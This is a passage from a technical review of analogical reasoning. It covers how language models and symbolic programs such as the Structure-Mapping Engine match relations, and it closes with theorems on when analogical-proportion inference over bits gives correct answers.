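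This is weaker evidence than Yang and colleagues have for their heads, because Minegishi and colleagues mostly observed that the changes happened together, without intervening to show that one causes the other. The model's success also depended on how they wrote the prompt. When they removed the markers around the numbers, the probability of 7 fell to 0.09 and the model favoured 6.

Another study casts some doubt on whether language models solve word analogies by addition. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models 846 problems such as "king is to queen as man is to …". On the classic parallelogram theory, the answer lies near queen − king + man. People rated the models' answers slightly higher than other people's on average, but not when the comparison covered only the most common answers. The better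 answers fitted the theory more closely when Liu and colleagues measured the fit in GloVe, a separate set of word embeddings. The fit in the internal representations of four of the models predicted people's ratings much less well, and they found little evidence that the models represent the parallelogram internally. The study leaves open whether models use addition for new sets of things defined in a prompt.

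### Transfer between things that share a property

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of how representations could come to line up. It defines an analogical argument as one that starts from two things with some shared properties and concludes that a further property of one probably belongs to the other. For instance, chairs and sofas are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, so a chair is probably furniture too.

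They proved that a simplified transformer makes this inference if it trains on all the facts together and the shared properties occur often enough. Because "chair" and "sofa" must both lead to "resting", training gives them nearly the same internal representation. When the network then learns that "sofa" leads to "furniture", it also learns that "chair" does.

The network makes the inference if it learns the shared property before the category. If it instead learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and only later that a sofa is for resting, the two representations stay almost perpendicular. The network then does no better than chance on the inference, even though it fits every fact it has seen. In the proof, the second phase of training changes only the last layer, which makes this failure more likely, but GPT-2 failed in the same way when Xu and colleagues trained all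 its layers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model made the inference. GPT-2 was trained on artificial facts, and the other models were pretrained and fine-tuned on English sentences.

| Order of training | GPT-2 | Llama-3-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 100 | 73 | 85 | 84 |
| Shared property first | 100 | 86 | 72 | 75 |
| Shared property last | 0.7 | 53 | 33 | 34 |

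The pretrained models did better than GPT-2 when the shared property came last, possibly because they had learned in pretraining that a chair is furniture.

Xu and colleagues extended the theory to chains such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". In their simplified setting, a network that learned both facts could not infer that A leads to C unless it also trained on the seemingly pointless fact that B is B. GPT-2 made the inference 99.7 per cent of the time when trained with these extra facts, and never without them. This is because the network represents B as an answer separately from B as a question until a training example connects them. This may explain the weak results of fine-tuning in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, where the model also learned each fact but could not always connect them. The theory concerns learning in the weights and does not explain how a model uses facts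 in its prompt.

### Rules or stored examples?

None of this shows that language models usually generalise by rule. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) argue that the models generalise from stored examples in at least one part of English, the use of "-ity" or "-ness" to turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

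Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, such as "pepulative", and checked whether GPT-J, an open model with public training data, assigned a higher probability to the noun with "-ity" or the one with "-ness". They compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs fitted to the same data. The rule program infers rules, such as "use -ity after -tive". The exemplar program stores every known word and picks the ending whose words are most similar to the new one overall. The two programs gave the same answers for "-able" and "-ish", so those endings could not show which program GPT-J resembled more. For "pepulative", the rule program chose "-ity". The exemplar program chose "-ness" if it counted every occurrence of a word, because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J also chose "-ness".

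Overall, the difference was small. For "-ous", the exemplar program agreed with GPT-J in 70.3 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for the better version of the rule program. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Hofmann and colleagues also argue from real words that GPT-J was more confident about the right noun when it had seen that noun often, even for very regular endings such as "-ish", whereas a rule would treat all these words alike. This shows that GPT-J stores a good deal about individual words, but a model could do that and still use a rule for words it has never seen.

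People also seem to form these nouns by analogy with known words, but they count each known word once, however often it occurs. The exemplar program that counted this way best matched the choices of 22 English speakers. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-J, agreeing with the speakers' preferred noun on only 44 per cent of the "-ive" words and 40 per cent of the "-ous" words.

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) also concludes that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar problems from their training, but it shows that fine-tuning can change this. Models trained on numbers of up to five digits could add numbers of up to twelve digits after fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples in which the model recited the rules of addition and followed them step by step.

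Whether a network uses rules or exemplars also depends on whether the information comes from training or from the prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) calls a learner rule-based if it relies on as few features as possible and exemplar-based if it uses them all. Suppose red squares and red circles are "yes" and blue squares are "no". A learner that relies on colour alone will label a blue circle "no". One that compares all the features will be undecided, because a blue circle is as similar to a red circle as to a blue square. Small transformers tended to be rule-based with information from training and exemplar-based with information from the prompt. Large pretrained models were more rule-based with information from the prompt, perhaps because this helps in predicting language.

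That seems to conflict with Hofmann and colleagues, who found exemplars in the weights. But colour determines the answer in every case in the example above, whereas no simple rule determines which "-ous" words take "-ness". The amount and variety of training also matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares two strategies for continuing a sequence in the prompt. A network can identify which process from its training produced the sequence and use what it has stored about that process, or it can estimate the pattern from the prompt alone. The strategy a transformer uses depends on how many processes it trained on and for how long.

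### Do these circuits reason by analogy?

Hofmann and colleagues call GPT-J's behaviour analogical, which is a standard use of the word in linguistics. "Pepulative" becomes "pepulativeness" because "manipulative" becomes "manipulativeness". But "manipulative" serves as the template because of its spelling, which is a surface similarity. This falls short of Premise 4, which requires the mechanism to match two situations by their relations, even when they have no items in common. Its answer should also change when only the relations change.

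An ordinary induction head fails this test because it matches tokens. Xu and colleagues' mechanism meets their own definition of analogy, but it can link "chair" and "sofa" through a single shared property, without any wider match between the relations around them.

The heads in Llama3-70B pass this test. The answer "wo" shares only its role with "ga" and "li", and the swapping experiments changed the answer by changing only the roles. Premise 2 is therefore false for this model and this kind of rule. The heads also come close to extracting a schema, because they reduce both examples to the same mark and use that mark to complete the third. However, the relations are simple. Besides repetition, Yang and colleagues have used swaps to study letter strings that move to the next or previous letter, according to *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*.

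Minegishi and colleagues' task is closer to what Forbus and colleagues mean by analogy, because the network has to use a whole system of relations to work out which things correspond. Their small networks can solve it, but only after training on most of the correspondences. Pretrained models get the correspondence from a few lines of a prompt, but the evidence for the mechanism is still correlational.

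## How does a program reason by analogy, step by step?

The heads that match examples in Llama3-70B developed during training. Since the 1980s, researchers have also written programs that match two situations by their relations, using rules that a person can read and check. The best known is the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which does the matching in the system that Forbus and colleagues propose as their remedy.

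SME implements a theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 to explain how people understand analogies. One situation, usually the better known, is the base, and the other is the target. To understand the analogy is to find which items in the two correspond, and the corresponding items need not look alike. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, list the constraints on a good match:

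- **One-to-one.** Each item in the base corresponds to at most one item in the target.
- **Parallel connectivity.** If two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too.
- **Identical relations.** By default, "attracts" can match only "attracts". Functions, which give a quantity such as mass or temperature, may match different functions if that lets a larger structure match.
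- **Systematicity.** A match between connected systems of relations is better than a match between isolated facts. Relations that govern other relations, such as "x causes y", count most.

### The solar system and the atom

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) tests the program on Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system. A shortened version of the paper's descriptions of the two systems is enough to show how the program works.

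| Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| A. GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)) | a. GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron)) |
| B. ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | b. ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
| C. REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) | c. REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus) |
| D. GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet)) | |
| E. CAUSE(AND(A, B), C) | |

**SME pairs everything that shares a name.** A goes with a, D with a, B with b and C with c, while E has no partner. SME also pairs each MASS term on the left with each one on the right, which gives four more pairings. Then it pairs the things the matched statements describe. Because B matches b, for example, it pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.

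**Find the conflicts.** A and D can't both correspond to a. Pairing the sun's mass with the electron's mass would make the sun correspond to the electron, which conflicts with B and b. SME keeps these pairings for now but records that they can't appear in the same mapping. It discards a pairing if the arguments cannot match. For example, in the full descriptions, gravity causes the attraction in the solar system, and opposite charges cause it in the atom. Both are CAUSE statements, but gravity and opposite charges have different names, so SME drops the pairing.

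**The program then groups and scores the remaining pairings.** Each pairing that is not inside another forms a group, called a kernel, with all the pairings beneath it. In a simple version of the scoring, a pairing gets 0.5 if the two names are the same, plus 80 per cent of the score of each pairing directly above it. The original program used the same two numbers but combined them by a more complicated rule than addition.

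| Kernel | Score |
|---|---|
| A with a (mass difference) | 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.72 = 3.74 |
| D with a (temperature difference) | 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.32 = 1.94 |
| B with b (attraction) | 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.30 |
| C with c (revolving) | 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.30 |
| Sun's mass with electron's mass | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 |
| Planet's mass with nucleus's mass | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 |

In the first row, each pair of masses scores 0.9 (0.5 for the shared name and 0.4 passed down from above), and each pair of objects gets 0.72 from the masses. Temperature and mass have different names, so the second row gets only the credit passed down.

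SME **merges the kernels greedily**. It starts with the best one and keeps adding the next best that does not conflict with those already chosen, until nothing more fits. Here it takes the mass difference, skips the temperature difference, and adds attraction and revolving, for a total of 6.34. Starting from the temperature difference gives 4.54, and the two crossed masses together give 1.80. The original program, with the full descriptions and its own way of combining credit, scored these three mappings 6.03, 4.04 and 1.87. The current version ignores any mapping that scores less than 80 per cent of the best, so it would return only the first.

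**Carry over what is missing.** Every part of E has a counterpart in the atom, but E as a whole does not. SME substitutes the counterparts into E and proposes a new statement, called a candidate inference: the nucleus is heavier than the electron and attracts it, and this causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus.

The scoring rule makes the program favour connected systems. If the description of the atom already contained its own version of E, the CAUSE and AND pairings would add only 1.4 by themselves. But because they sit at the top of the structure, they would also raise the score of every pairing below them, and the total would rise from 6.34 to about 13.4.

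A candidate inference is a guess. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, SME compares a block on a spring with a pendulum and proposes that the Earth is made of "something like" steel, because steel had no counterpart in the pendulum's description. The current program therefore gives each inference two scores, one for how much of the mapping supports it and one for how far it goes beyond the mapping. Neither score shows whether the inference is true, so other parts of a larger system have to check that.

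There is some evidence that people compare things in similar stages. When asked whether two things are the same or different, people answer "different" faster if the things are very unlike. SME would explain this by the small number of initial pairings, which lets the comparison stop early. To name a particular difference, however, the program must finish the mapping, which takes less time when the things are alike. SME therefore predicts that people will name a difference faster between similar things, and a 2012 experiment found that they do.

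### Finding an example to compare with

SME compares two descriptions, but a learner must first find a useful old example. People often fail at this, as with the story about the general and the fortress. Falkenhainer and colleagues used SME to study why. In one of their stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because the arrows have no feathers. The hawk offers some feathers, and the hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A second story has the same plot, but with a country that sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles are badly aimed. A third is about an eagle that gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots it.

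People judged stories that shared a plot to be the sounder matches, but they were more likely to remember an earlier story when the new one had similar characters and objects. SME's scores showed the same contrast. With rules that match systems of relations, the country story scored 22.4 as a match for the hawk story, and the eagle story scored 16.8. With rules that match only attributes and simple relations, the eagle story scored higher, 7.7 to 6.4. The researchers encoded only five sets of stories and wrote the descriptions themselves.

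MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), a retrieval program by Forbus, Gentner and Law (1995), builds in this contrast. In the first stage, the program only counts how often each relation, attribute and function occurs in a description, ignoring how they fit together. The counts form a vector, and the program compares two vectors by multiplying the matching counts and adding up the products. In the shortened example, GREATER occurs twice in the solar system and once in the atom, MASS twice in each, and ATTRACTS and REVOLVES-AROUND once in each. The sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 8, the number of same-name pairings that SME made in its first step. The full program divides the counts by the size of each description, so that long descriptions don't score higher just because they are long.

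This takes little enough computation to do for every example in memory. But "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog" have the same vector, so the second stage runs SME in full on the best candidates, up to three.

The first stage can miss a good analogy that shares little vocabulary with the new problem. Forbus and colleagues regard this as realistic, because people's memory behaves the same way. But it is a drawback for a learning program, since the second stage can't choose an example that the first has left out.

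### Three examples, one schema

A program called SAGE generalises from examples. It stores the first example of a concept unchanged. When another arrives, it compares the two using SME. If their similarity score is above a set threshold, it merges them into a generalisation and records how often each fact has occurred. Later examples join a generalisation or, if too different, stay separate.

Suppose the program is learning the syllable rule and describes each sentence by its syllables, their order and the relation SAME(first, third). It hears "ga ti ga", then "li na li", then "ga na ga", and eventually all sixteen ABA sentences from the infant experiment. The table shows the share of the sentences heard so far for which each fact is true.

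| Fact | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third are the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First is "ga" | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| First is "li" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second is "ti" | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second is "na" | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

After three sentences, only the repetition and the order of the syllables have held every time. Facts about particular syllables fade as more sentences arrive, leaving the schema X Y X with some traces of the example sentences. A new sentence such as "wo fe wo" matches both the repetition and the order, while "wo fe fe" can match only one of them at a time.

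SAGE can also keep several generalisations for one concept. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, the program receives a sparrow, a thrush, a starling and a finch, all labelled "bird", and forms something like the concept of a songbird. A stork is too different, so the program stores it separately. When it then receives a heron and an egret, it combines them with the stork into a second generalisation, of tall birds with long legs.

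To classify a new item, the system uses MAC/FAC to search the generalisations and stored examples of all the candidate concepts, then gives the item the label of the best match. Adding a concept requires no retraining.

### How few examples are enough?

The most independent test used physics problems from the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the exam, wrote the problems and did the testing. The learner was Companion, a system that uses SME, MAC/FAC and SAGE. It could solve equations and had some general problem-solving strategies, but it knew no physics equations.

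A typical problem is to find how far a ball dropped from a 100-metre building has fallen after four seconds. Companion looked for a solved problem with the same kind of event, matched the two, and used the candidate inferences to find equations and assumptions it could apply. If the retrieved problem was about throwing instead of dropping, Companion rejected it and searched again. If it found no suitable problem, it gave no answer.

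The testers wanted to know whether practice on one set of problems would help Companion with a changed set. They made six kinds of change, such as asking for a different quantity, adding irrelevant events or combining two problems into one. Another kind changed the numbers in a way that altered the outcome. For example, the ball would hit the ground before the four seconds were up if the building was only 10 metres high. Companion took five quizzes of four problems each and received worked solutions after every quiz. It then took four quizzes of changed problems. For comparison, the testers erased its memory of the earlier quizzes and gave it only the changed problems. They ran this whole procedure five times for each kind of change, with new problems each time.

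In this test, one or two earlier examples were enough, and Companion transferred what it had learned under all six kinds of change. The test compared Companion with a version of itself that had not had the first five quizzes, and it included no neural network. The result shows that learning by analogy can work with very few examples, but not how well this kind of learning compares with a neural network's.

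Two simulated students described in *SMTB* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2026), the Apprentice Learner and AI2T, also use structure mapping to learn school procedures from an automated tutor. They often master a procedure in 12 or fewer practice problems, starting with limited prior knowledge and no pretrained model. Weitekamp and MacLellan call this many orders of magnitude faster than neural approaches such as reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, but they give no figures for the networks. The clearest measured comparisons are still the earlier ones, on syllable patterns and on judging whether statements are likely to be true.

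All of these learners were given ready-made descriptions of their examples, which the networks in the earlier experiments were not. The description in the worked example above included SAME(first, third) from the start, a relation that image networks had great trouble finding. Companion's problems came as logical statements that already named the events and quantities. A count of the examples leaves out the work of writing these descriptions.

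### Who writes the descriptions?

Mitchell's point that making the descriptions is much of the work of analogy is an old objection to SME. The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made it in 1992. *FAME* (Jacob, Shani and Shahaf, 2023) quotes their remark that in the descriptions of the solar system and the atom, "the common structure is immediately apparent".

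The full descriptions support this. The solar system description contains a sun, one unnamed planet and twelve expressions about them, and the atom description contains two objects and nine expressions. Neither includes moons, comets or colours. Both use the same words for mass, attraction and revolving. If the atom's description had used ORBITS instead of REVOLVES-AROUND, SME's default rules would not have matched the two relations.

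An experiment by Falkenhainer and colleagues shows how much SME's mappings depend on shared names. They had SME compare water flowing between two containers with heat flowing from coffee to an ice cube. Under the standard rules, SME made 14 pairings and three mappings, and the best mapping matched pressure with temperature. They then let SME pair any two statements or terms, whatever their names. It made 74 pairings and 26 mappings, and four mappings tied for the best score. Two of these matched pressure with temperature, and two matched the containers' diameters with temperature.

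Forbus and colleagues acknowledge the danger, which they call tailorability. Modellers may, often unknowingly, choose descriptions that make the program give the answer they want. They point out that many well-known models of analogy have only ever run on descriptions written by hand. Their remedy is to get the descriptions from another program or institution. For Companion, the Educational Testing Service produced the problems and solutions in logical form, without knowing how the system worked.

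For visual puzzles, a program called CogSketch produces the descriptions. The researchers paste in drawings, and CogSketch computes relations such as "above", "inside" and "partially overlapping". In one test, first given to North Americans and to the Mundurukú, an Indigenous people of South America, the task is to pick the odd one out of six pictures. The model solved 39 of the 45 problems, and the ones it missed were among the hardest for people. On the standard version of Raven's matrices, a related model did as well as people at the 75th percentile.

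These descriptions are also much larger than the one of the atom. The physics problems averaged 87 relations each, and one had 298.

This answers the objection that researchers tailor each description to its analogy. It does not fully answer the deeper objection, because people still chose which relations CogSketch looks for, and Companion's problems used the vocabulary of Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base. In the moral-reasoning tests, people also rewrote each story in simplified English before a program translated it. A system like this can learn a new combination of relations from a few examples, but people have to supply the relations.

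### Letting networks do part of the work

Networks could help by writing the descriptions or by matching them. *FAME* takes the first approach. The user enters only two lists of names, such as "sun, Earth, gravity" and "nucleus, electrons, electric force". The program looks for relations between the members of each list in databases of common knowledge, Google's suggested searches and GPT-3's answers. It uses a network to measure how similar two phrases are, so that "revolve around" can match "orbit". It then searches for the mapping whose relations agree best overall.

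FAME mapped 81.2 per cent of 80 simple word analogies correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On larger problems, it got the whole mapping right 77.8 per cent of the time, compared with 13.1 per cent for guessing. When Jacob and colleagues removed GPT-3 from the program, accuracy on the simple analogies between distant subjects fell from 77.5 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The program therefore needs few examples partly because GPT-3 had already been trained on so much text.

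FAME also finds only relations that are common knowledge, such as the Earth revolving around the Sun. It cannot describe a particular situation, such as which book is on which table, as a learner must do after seeing a new example. It finds relations between pairs of things but not relations between relations, so it has no equivalent of the CAUSE statement that SME used to make its inference about the atom.

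*Neural Analogical Matching* (Crouse, Nakos and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network for the matching step. The Analogical Matching Network receives two symbolic descriptions and selects the correspondences one at a time. No built-in rule forces its choices to be one-to-one or consistent, so it must learn these constraints from data. The researchers trained it on 100,000 artificial pairs of descriptions. They replaced the names of relations with random labels each time, so that the network would have to rely on structure and could handle names it had never seen. Then they tested it on descriptions that earlier studies had given to SME.

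| Problems | Score as a share of SME's (%) | Mappings without errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 95.5 | 56.4 |
| Moral dilemmas | 95.8 | 32.9 |
| Geometric analogies | 104.0 | 78.8 |

The scores look better than the error rates because Crouse and colleagues left invalid correspondences out of the scores. The results also depend on running the network 16 times per problem, with new random labels each time, and keeping the mapping that agreed best with the others. With a single run, only 9.3 per cent of the mappings for moral dilemmas had no errors.

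This is further evidence against a strong form of premise 2, since a network can learn to align two relational descriptions and then do so imperfectly in new subjects. But it learned this from 100,000 examples, and someone still has to write the descriptions for it.

For pictures, Ichien, Liu and colleagues proposed using a neural network to recognise objects and a general procedure to compare them. The learning then happens in object recognition, where large amounts of data are available. But any mistake the network makes carries over into the description that the procedure uses for the comparison.

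### The cost of the best match

Even with perfect descriptions, finding the best match takes a lot of computation. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair ten objects with ten others one-to-one, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways for twenty. Relations rule out most of these, but no known method avoids such explosive growth in the worst case. The original SME built every consistent mapping, so its running time could grow as the factorial of the number of kernels.

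Greedy merging avoids this. For descriptions with n items, the current SME takes time proportional to at most n² log n. However, an early choice may turn out badly, usually when many large kernels conflict with one another. An early version of greedy merging found the same best mapping as the exhaustive method in 52 of 56 test analogies.

Weitekamp and MacLellan found that SME leaves more room for improvement on large problems. Their program, SMTB, matches one item at a time instead of whole kernels. At each step, it estimates how much every possible pairing could still add to the final score. Simply adding up everything a pairing might support goes wrong in the comparison of water and heat. It would match water with coffee because both are liquids, and this would block the correct match between water and heat.

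SMTB makes a tighter estimate by looking one step ahead and counting only support that can hold at the same time. In one example, a pairing seems to be worth 4/3, but half of its support conflicts with the other half, so it is worth only 2/3. SMTB correctly chooses another pairing, which is worth 1 and has no conflicts.

Weitekamp and MacLellan ran both programs on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier SME research. SME took 71 seconds for the whole set. The fastest version of SMTB took about 6 seconds, and SMTB took about 8.5 seconds when it tried three starting points, as SME does. Some of the difference may come from the programming languages, because SMTB is written in C++ and SME in Lisp.

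For small problems, SMTB and SME found about equally good matches. For descriptions with more than 128 items, SMTB's matches scored 80 per cent higher than SME's on SMTB's measure and 52 per cent higher on SME's. Most of the gain came from the physics problems, where SMTB matched an average of 23 expressions and SME about 13.

SMTB also drops two of SME's requirements. SME matches two statements only if all their parts match, including the objects. Weitekamp and MacLellan describe a student who rewrites 4x + 1 = 3² as 4x + 1 = 9. SME matches the left-hand sides but can't match the equations as wholes, because the 3 and the 2 have no counterparts. As a result, it doesn't detect that only the right-hand side changed. SMTB finds the match, which helps a simulated student work out what happened between two lines of a solution.

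The other requirement is the extra credit for relations that govern other relations. Weitekamp and MacLellan argue that whether one relation governs another often depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. A family tree written only as statements about parents and children has plenty of structure but no relations between relations, so the extra credit can't help SME there. SMTB rewards items just for being connected, and it still found good matches in deeply nested descriptions. This suggests that a program can do without the extra credit, but it doesn't settle whether people prefer relations that govern other relations or just larger connected systems. Weitekamp and MacLellan propose experiments to test which it is. They measured SMTB's speed and the size of its matches, but haven't yet tested whether the larger matches lead to better inferences or let a learner manage with fewer examples.

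## When does inference by analogy give the right answer?

SME's inferences about what is missing from the target are only guesses. For a simpler kind of analogy, the analogical proportion, researchers have worked out exactly when such guesses are always right. An analogical proportion is a statement of the form "a is to b as c is to d". Here a, b, c and d are rows of bits, which are compared position by position, with no relations to match.

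### Two definitions for bits

For ordinary numbers, one meaning of "a is to b as c is to d" is a − b = c − d, so 3 is to 5 as 10 is to 12. If a, b, c and d are single bits, the equation holds for six of the sixteen possible patterns:

0000, 1111, 0011, 1100, 0101, 1010

Each pattern gives the values of a, b, c and d in that order. In the 1980s the American researcher Sheldon Klein proposed a looser definition, a ⊕ b = c ⊕ d, which requires only that b differ from a exactly when d differs from c. It adds the patterns 0110 and 1001, making eight in total. Oddly, it also implies that if a is to b as c is to d, then b is to a as c is to d. Under the six-pattern definition, going from 0 to 1 is not like going from 1 to 0.

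Four rows of bits stand in proportion if the bits in every position do. The inference rule then says that if four inputs stand in proportion, their labels do too. A learner that knows the labels of a, b and c can therefore solve

f(a) : f(b) :: f(c) : x

and take x as the label of d. *From numerical proportions to analogical proportions between probabilities*, a 2026 paper, classes the rule as a special form of the "analogical jump", in which two things share one property, one of them has a second property, and the learner assumes that the other has it too. Logic alone does not justify the jump.

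Under the eight-pattern definition of analogy, there is always a solution, x = f(a) ⊕ f(b) ⊕ f(c). The six-pattern definition gives the same solution when one exists, but 0 : 1 :: 1 : x and 1 : 0 :: 0 : x have none.

### Eleven answers from five examples

In the parity task, an input's label is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Parity is a good test because changing any single bit of the input changes the label. Suppose the learner knows the labels of five inputs: 0 for 0000, and 1 for each of 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001.

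To label 1100, it can use 0000, 1000 and 0100. The four inputs have the pattern 0101 in the first position, 0011 in the second, and 0000 in the last two, and all three patterns are valid. The labels of the three examples give 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, which is correct. The eight-pattern rule labels the other ten inputs correctly in the same way.

| Input | Derived from | Labels | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0000, 1000, 0100 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 |
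| 1010 | 0000, 1000, 0010 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 |
| 1001 | 0000, 1000, 0001 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0000, 0100, 0010 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 |
| 0101 | 0000, 0100, 0001 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0000, 0010, 0001 | 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 |
| 1110 | 1000, 0100, 0010 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1000, 0100, 0001 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 1 |
| 1011 | 1000, 0010, 0001 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0100, 0010, 0001 | 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 | 1 |
| 1111 | 0000, 1100, 0011 | 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 | 0 |

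The last row uses two labels that the rule produced, because no three of the original examples form a proportion with 1111. All eleven answers are right.

A learner that copies the label of the most similar example does much worse. The examples closest to 1100 are 1000 and 0100, each one bit away and labelled 1, so it answers 1. It also answers 1 for every other unseen input, and is right only for the four that contain three 1s. *Making the best of cases by approximation, interpolation and extrapolation* distinguishes the two methods by how many stored cases a learner uses at once. Approximation works from one similar case, while extrapolation uses three cases and a proportion, and can handle a problem far from all of them.

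The six-pattern rule gives no answer here, so it makes no errors. For 1100, the inputs are in proportion, but the labels lead to 0 : 1 :: 1 : x, which has no solution under the rule. For 1110, the inputs are not in proportion, since their first bits form the pattern 1001. With other examples, the rule can give the right answer for parity. Given 0011, 1111 and 0000, which all have the label 0, it correctly concludes that 1100 has the label 0.

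### The functions for which the rule never fails

Inference by analogy can give the wrong answer even for logical AND on two bits, where the label is 1 only for the input 11. Suppose the learner knows that 00, 01 and 10 all have the label 0. The four inputs form an analogical proportion, 00 : 01 :: 10 : 11, under both definitions, so the learner solves 0 : 0 :: 0 : x to label 11. This gives x = 0, but the correct label is 1.

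Couceiro, Hug and colleagues proved in *Analogy-preserving Functions* (2017) that the rule makes no errors, whatever examples it starts from, if and only if the function is affine. An affine function is an exclusive-or of some of the input bits, possibly negated. Parity is affine and AND is not. The result is the same for both definitions.

One half of the proof is short. Under either definition, d = a ⊕ b ⊕ c in every position. If f is affine, then

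f(a) ⊕ f(b) ⊕ f(c) = f(a ⊕ b ⊕ c) = f(d)

because the exclusive-or can be taken before or after applying f. The constant that may negate the result appears three times on the left, and two of the three cancel. The left-hand side is the rule's answer whenever it gives one, so the answer is right.

The other half is to show that every non-affine function contains an AND. This sketch follows a shorter version of the argument by Couceiro and Lehtonen (2022), in *Galois theory for analogical classifiers*.

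1. Any function of bits is an exclusive-or of products of its inputs, such as x₁ ⊕ x₂x₃x₄. If the function is not affine, at least one product contains two or more inputs.
2. Choose the smallest such product. Fix every input outside it at 0, and fix all but two of the inputs inside it at 1.
3. Only two inputs, u and v, can still vary, and the function has become uv ⊕ αu ⊕ βv ⊕ γ, where α, β and γ are each 0 or 1.
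4. Whatever α, β and γ are, three of the four possible inputs now have the same label and the remaining one has the opposite label.
5. Give the learner those three inputs. They stand in proportion with the fourth, so the rule gives the fourth the label they share, which is wrong.

For x₁ ⊕ x₂x₃x₄, for example, one can fix x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 1, which leaves x₃x₄, or plain AND.

Few functions are affine, so the theorem rules out most functions a learner might need to learn. Similar results hold for attributes with more than two values, such as colour. For six-pattern proportions and a yes-or-no label, researchers later found that under a stricter condition the safe functions either depend on a single attribute or turn each attribute into a bit and take the exclusive-or of those bits.

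### Functions that are nearly affine

A rule that is perfect for affine functions could still be useful for functions close to them. Couceiro and colleagues tested this with the parity of eight bits, reversing each label with probability ε. They gave the six-pattern rule a random subset of the 256 inputs as examples. When several sets of three examples gave predictions for the same new input, they used the majority answer.

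With no reversed labels, every answer was right. As ε grew, accuracy fell almost in a straight line, until at an ε of 0.3 to 0.4 the answers were about as good as coin tosses. Accuracy fell faster with fewer examples, because fewer votes decided each answer. In few-shot learning, a handful of examples may supply only one set of three, as in the parity table above, so there are no other votes to correct an error.

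The rule also did well on some functions that are far from affine. On the Monk's problems, three standard test problems for learning programs, Couceiro and colleagues used 30 per cent of all possible inputs as examples. The table shows the percentage of right answers from a single set of three examples and from the majority.

| Problem | Six patterns, single | Six patterns, majority | Eight patterns, single | Eight patterns, majority |
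|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 | 73 | 96 | 62 | 96 |
| Monk 2 | 69 | 96 | 60 | 84 |
| Monk 3 | 87 | 98 | 77 | 95 |

Voting made up for many individual errors. The eight-pattern rule, which did so well on parity, was the weaker of the two rules. The theorem does not explain these results, and 30 per cent of all possible inputs is far more than a handful of examples.

In 2018 the same researchers, Couceiro, Hug and colleagues, published what appeared to be a guarantee in *Behavior of Analogical Inference w.r.t. Boolean Functions*. They considered a function that differs from some affine function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. They argued that, for a randomly chosen set of examples, the probability that the rule makes any error is at most 4ε, because an error requires the two functions to differ on at least one of a, b, c and d, and each of these has probability at most ε. Their experiments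 seemed to confirm the bound.

Cunha, Lepage and colleagues disproved the bound in *Generalizing Analogical Inference from Boolean to Continuous Domains* (2025, for the AAAI 2026 conference). They used a function of four bits whose label is 1 for 1111 and 0 for everything else. It differs from the affine function "always 0" on one input in sixteen, so the bound allows an error probability of at most 4/16, or 0.25. They then checked every set of examples without 1111 for three members that stand in proportion with 1111. When a set has three such members, the rule wrongly answers 0 for 1111, and this happens in at least 42 per cent of all possible sets of examples.

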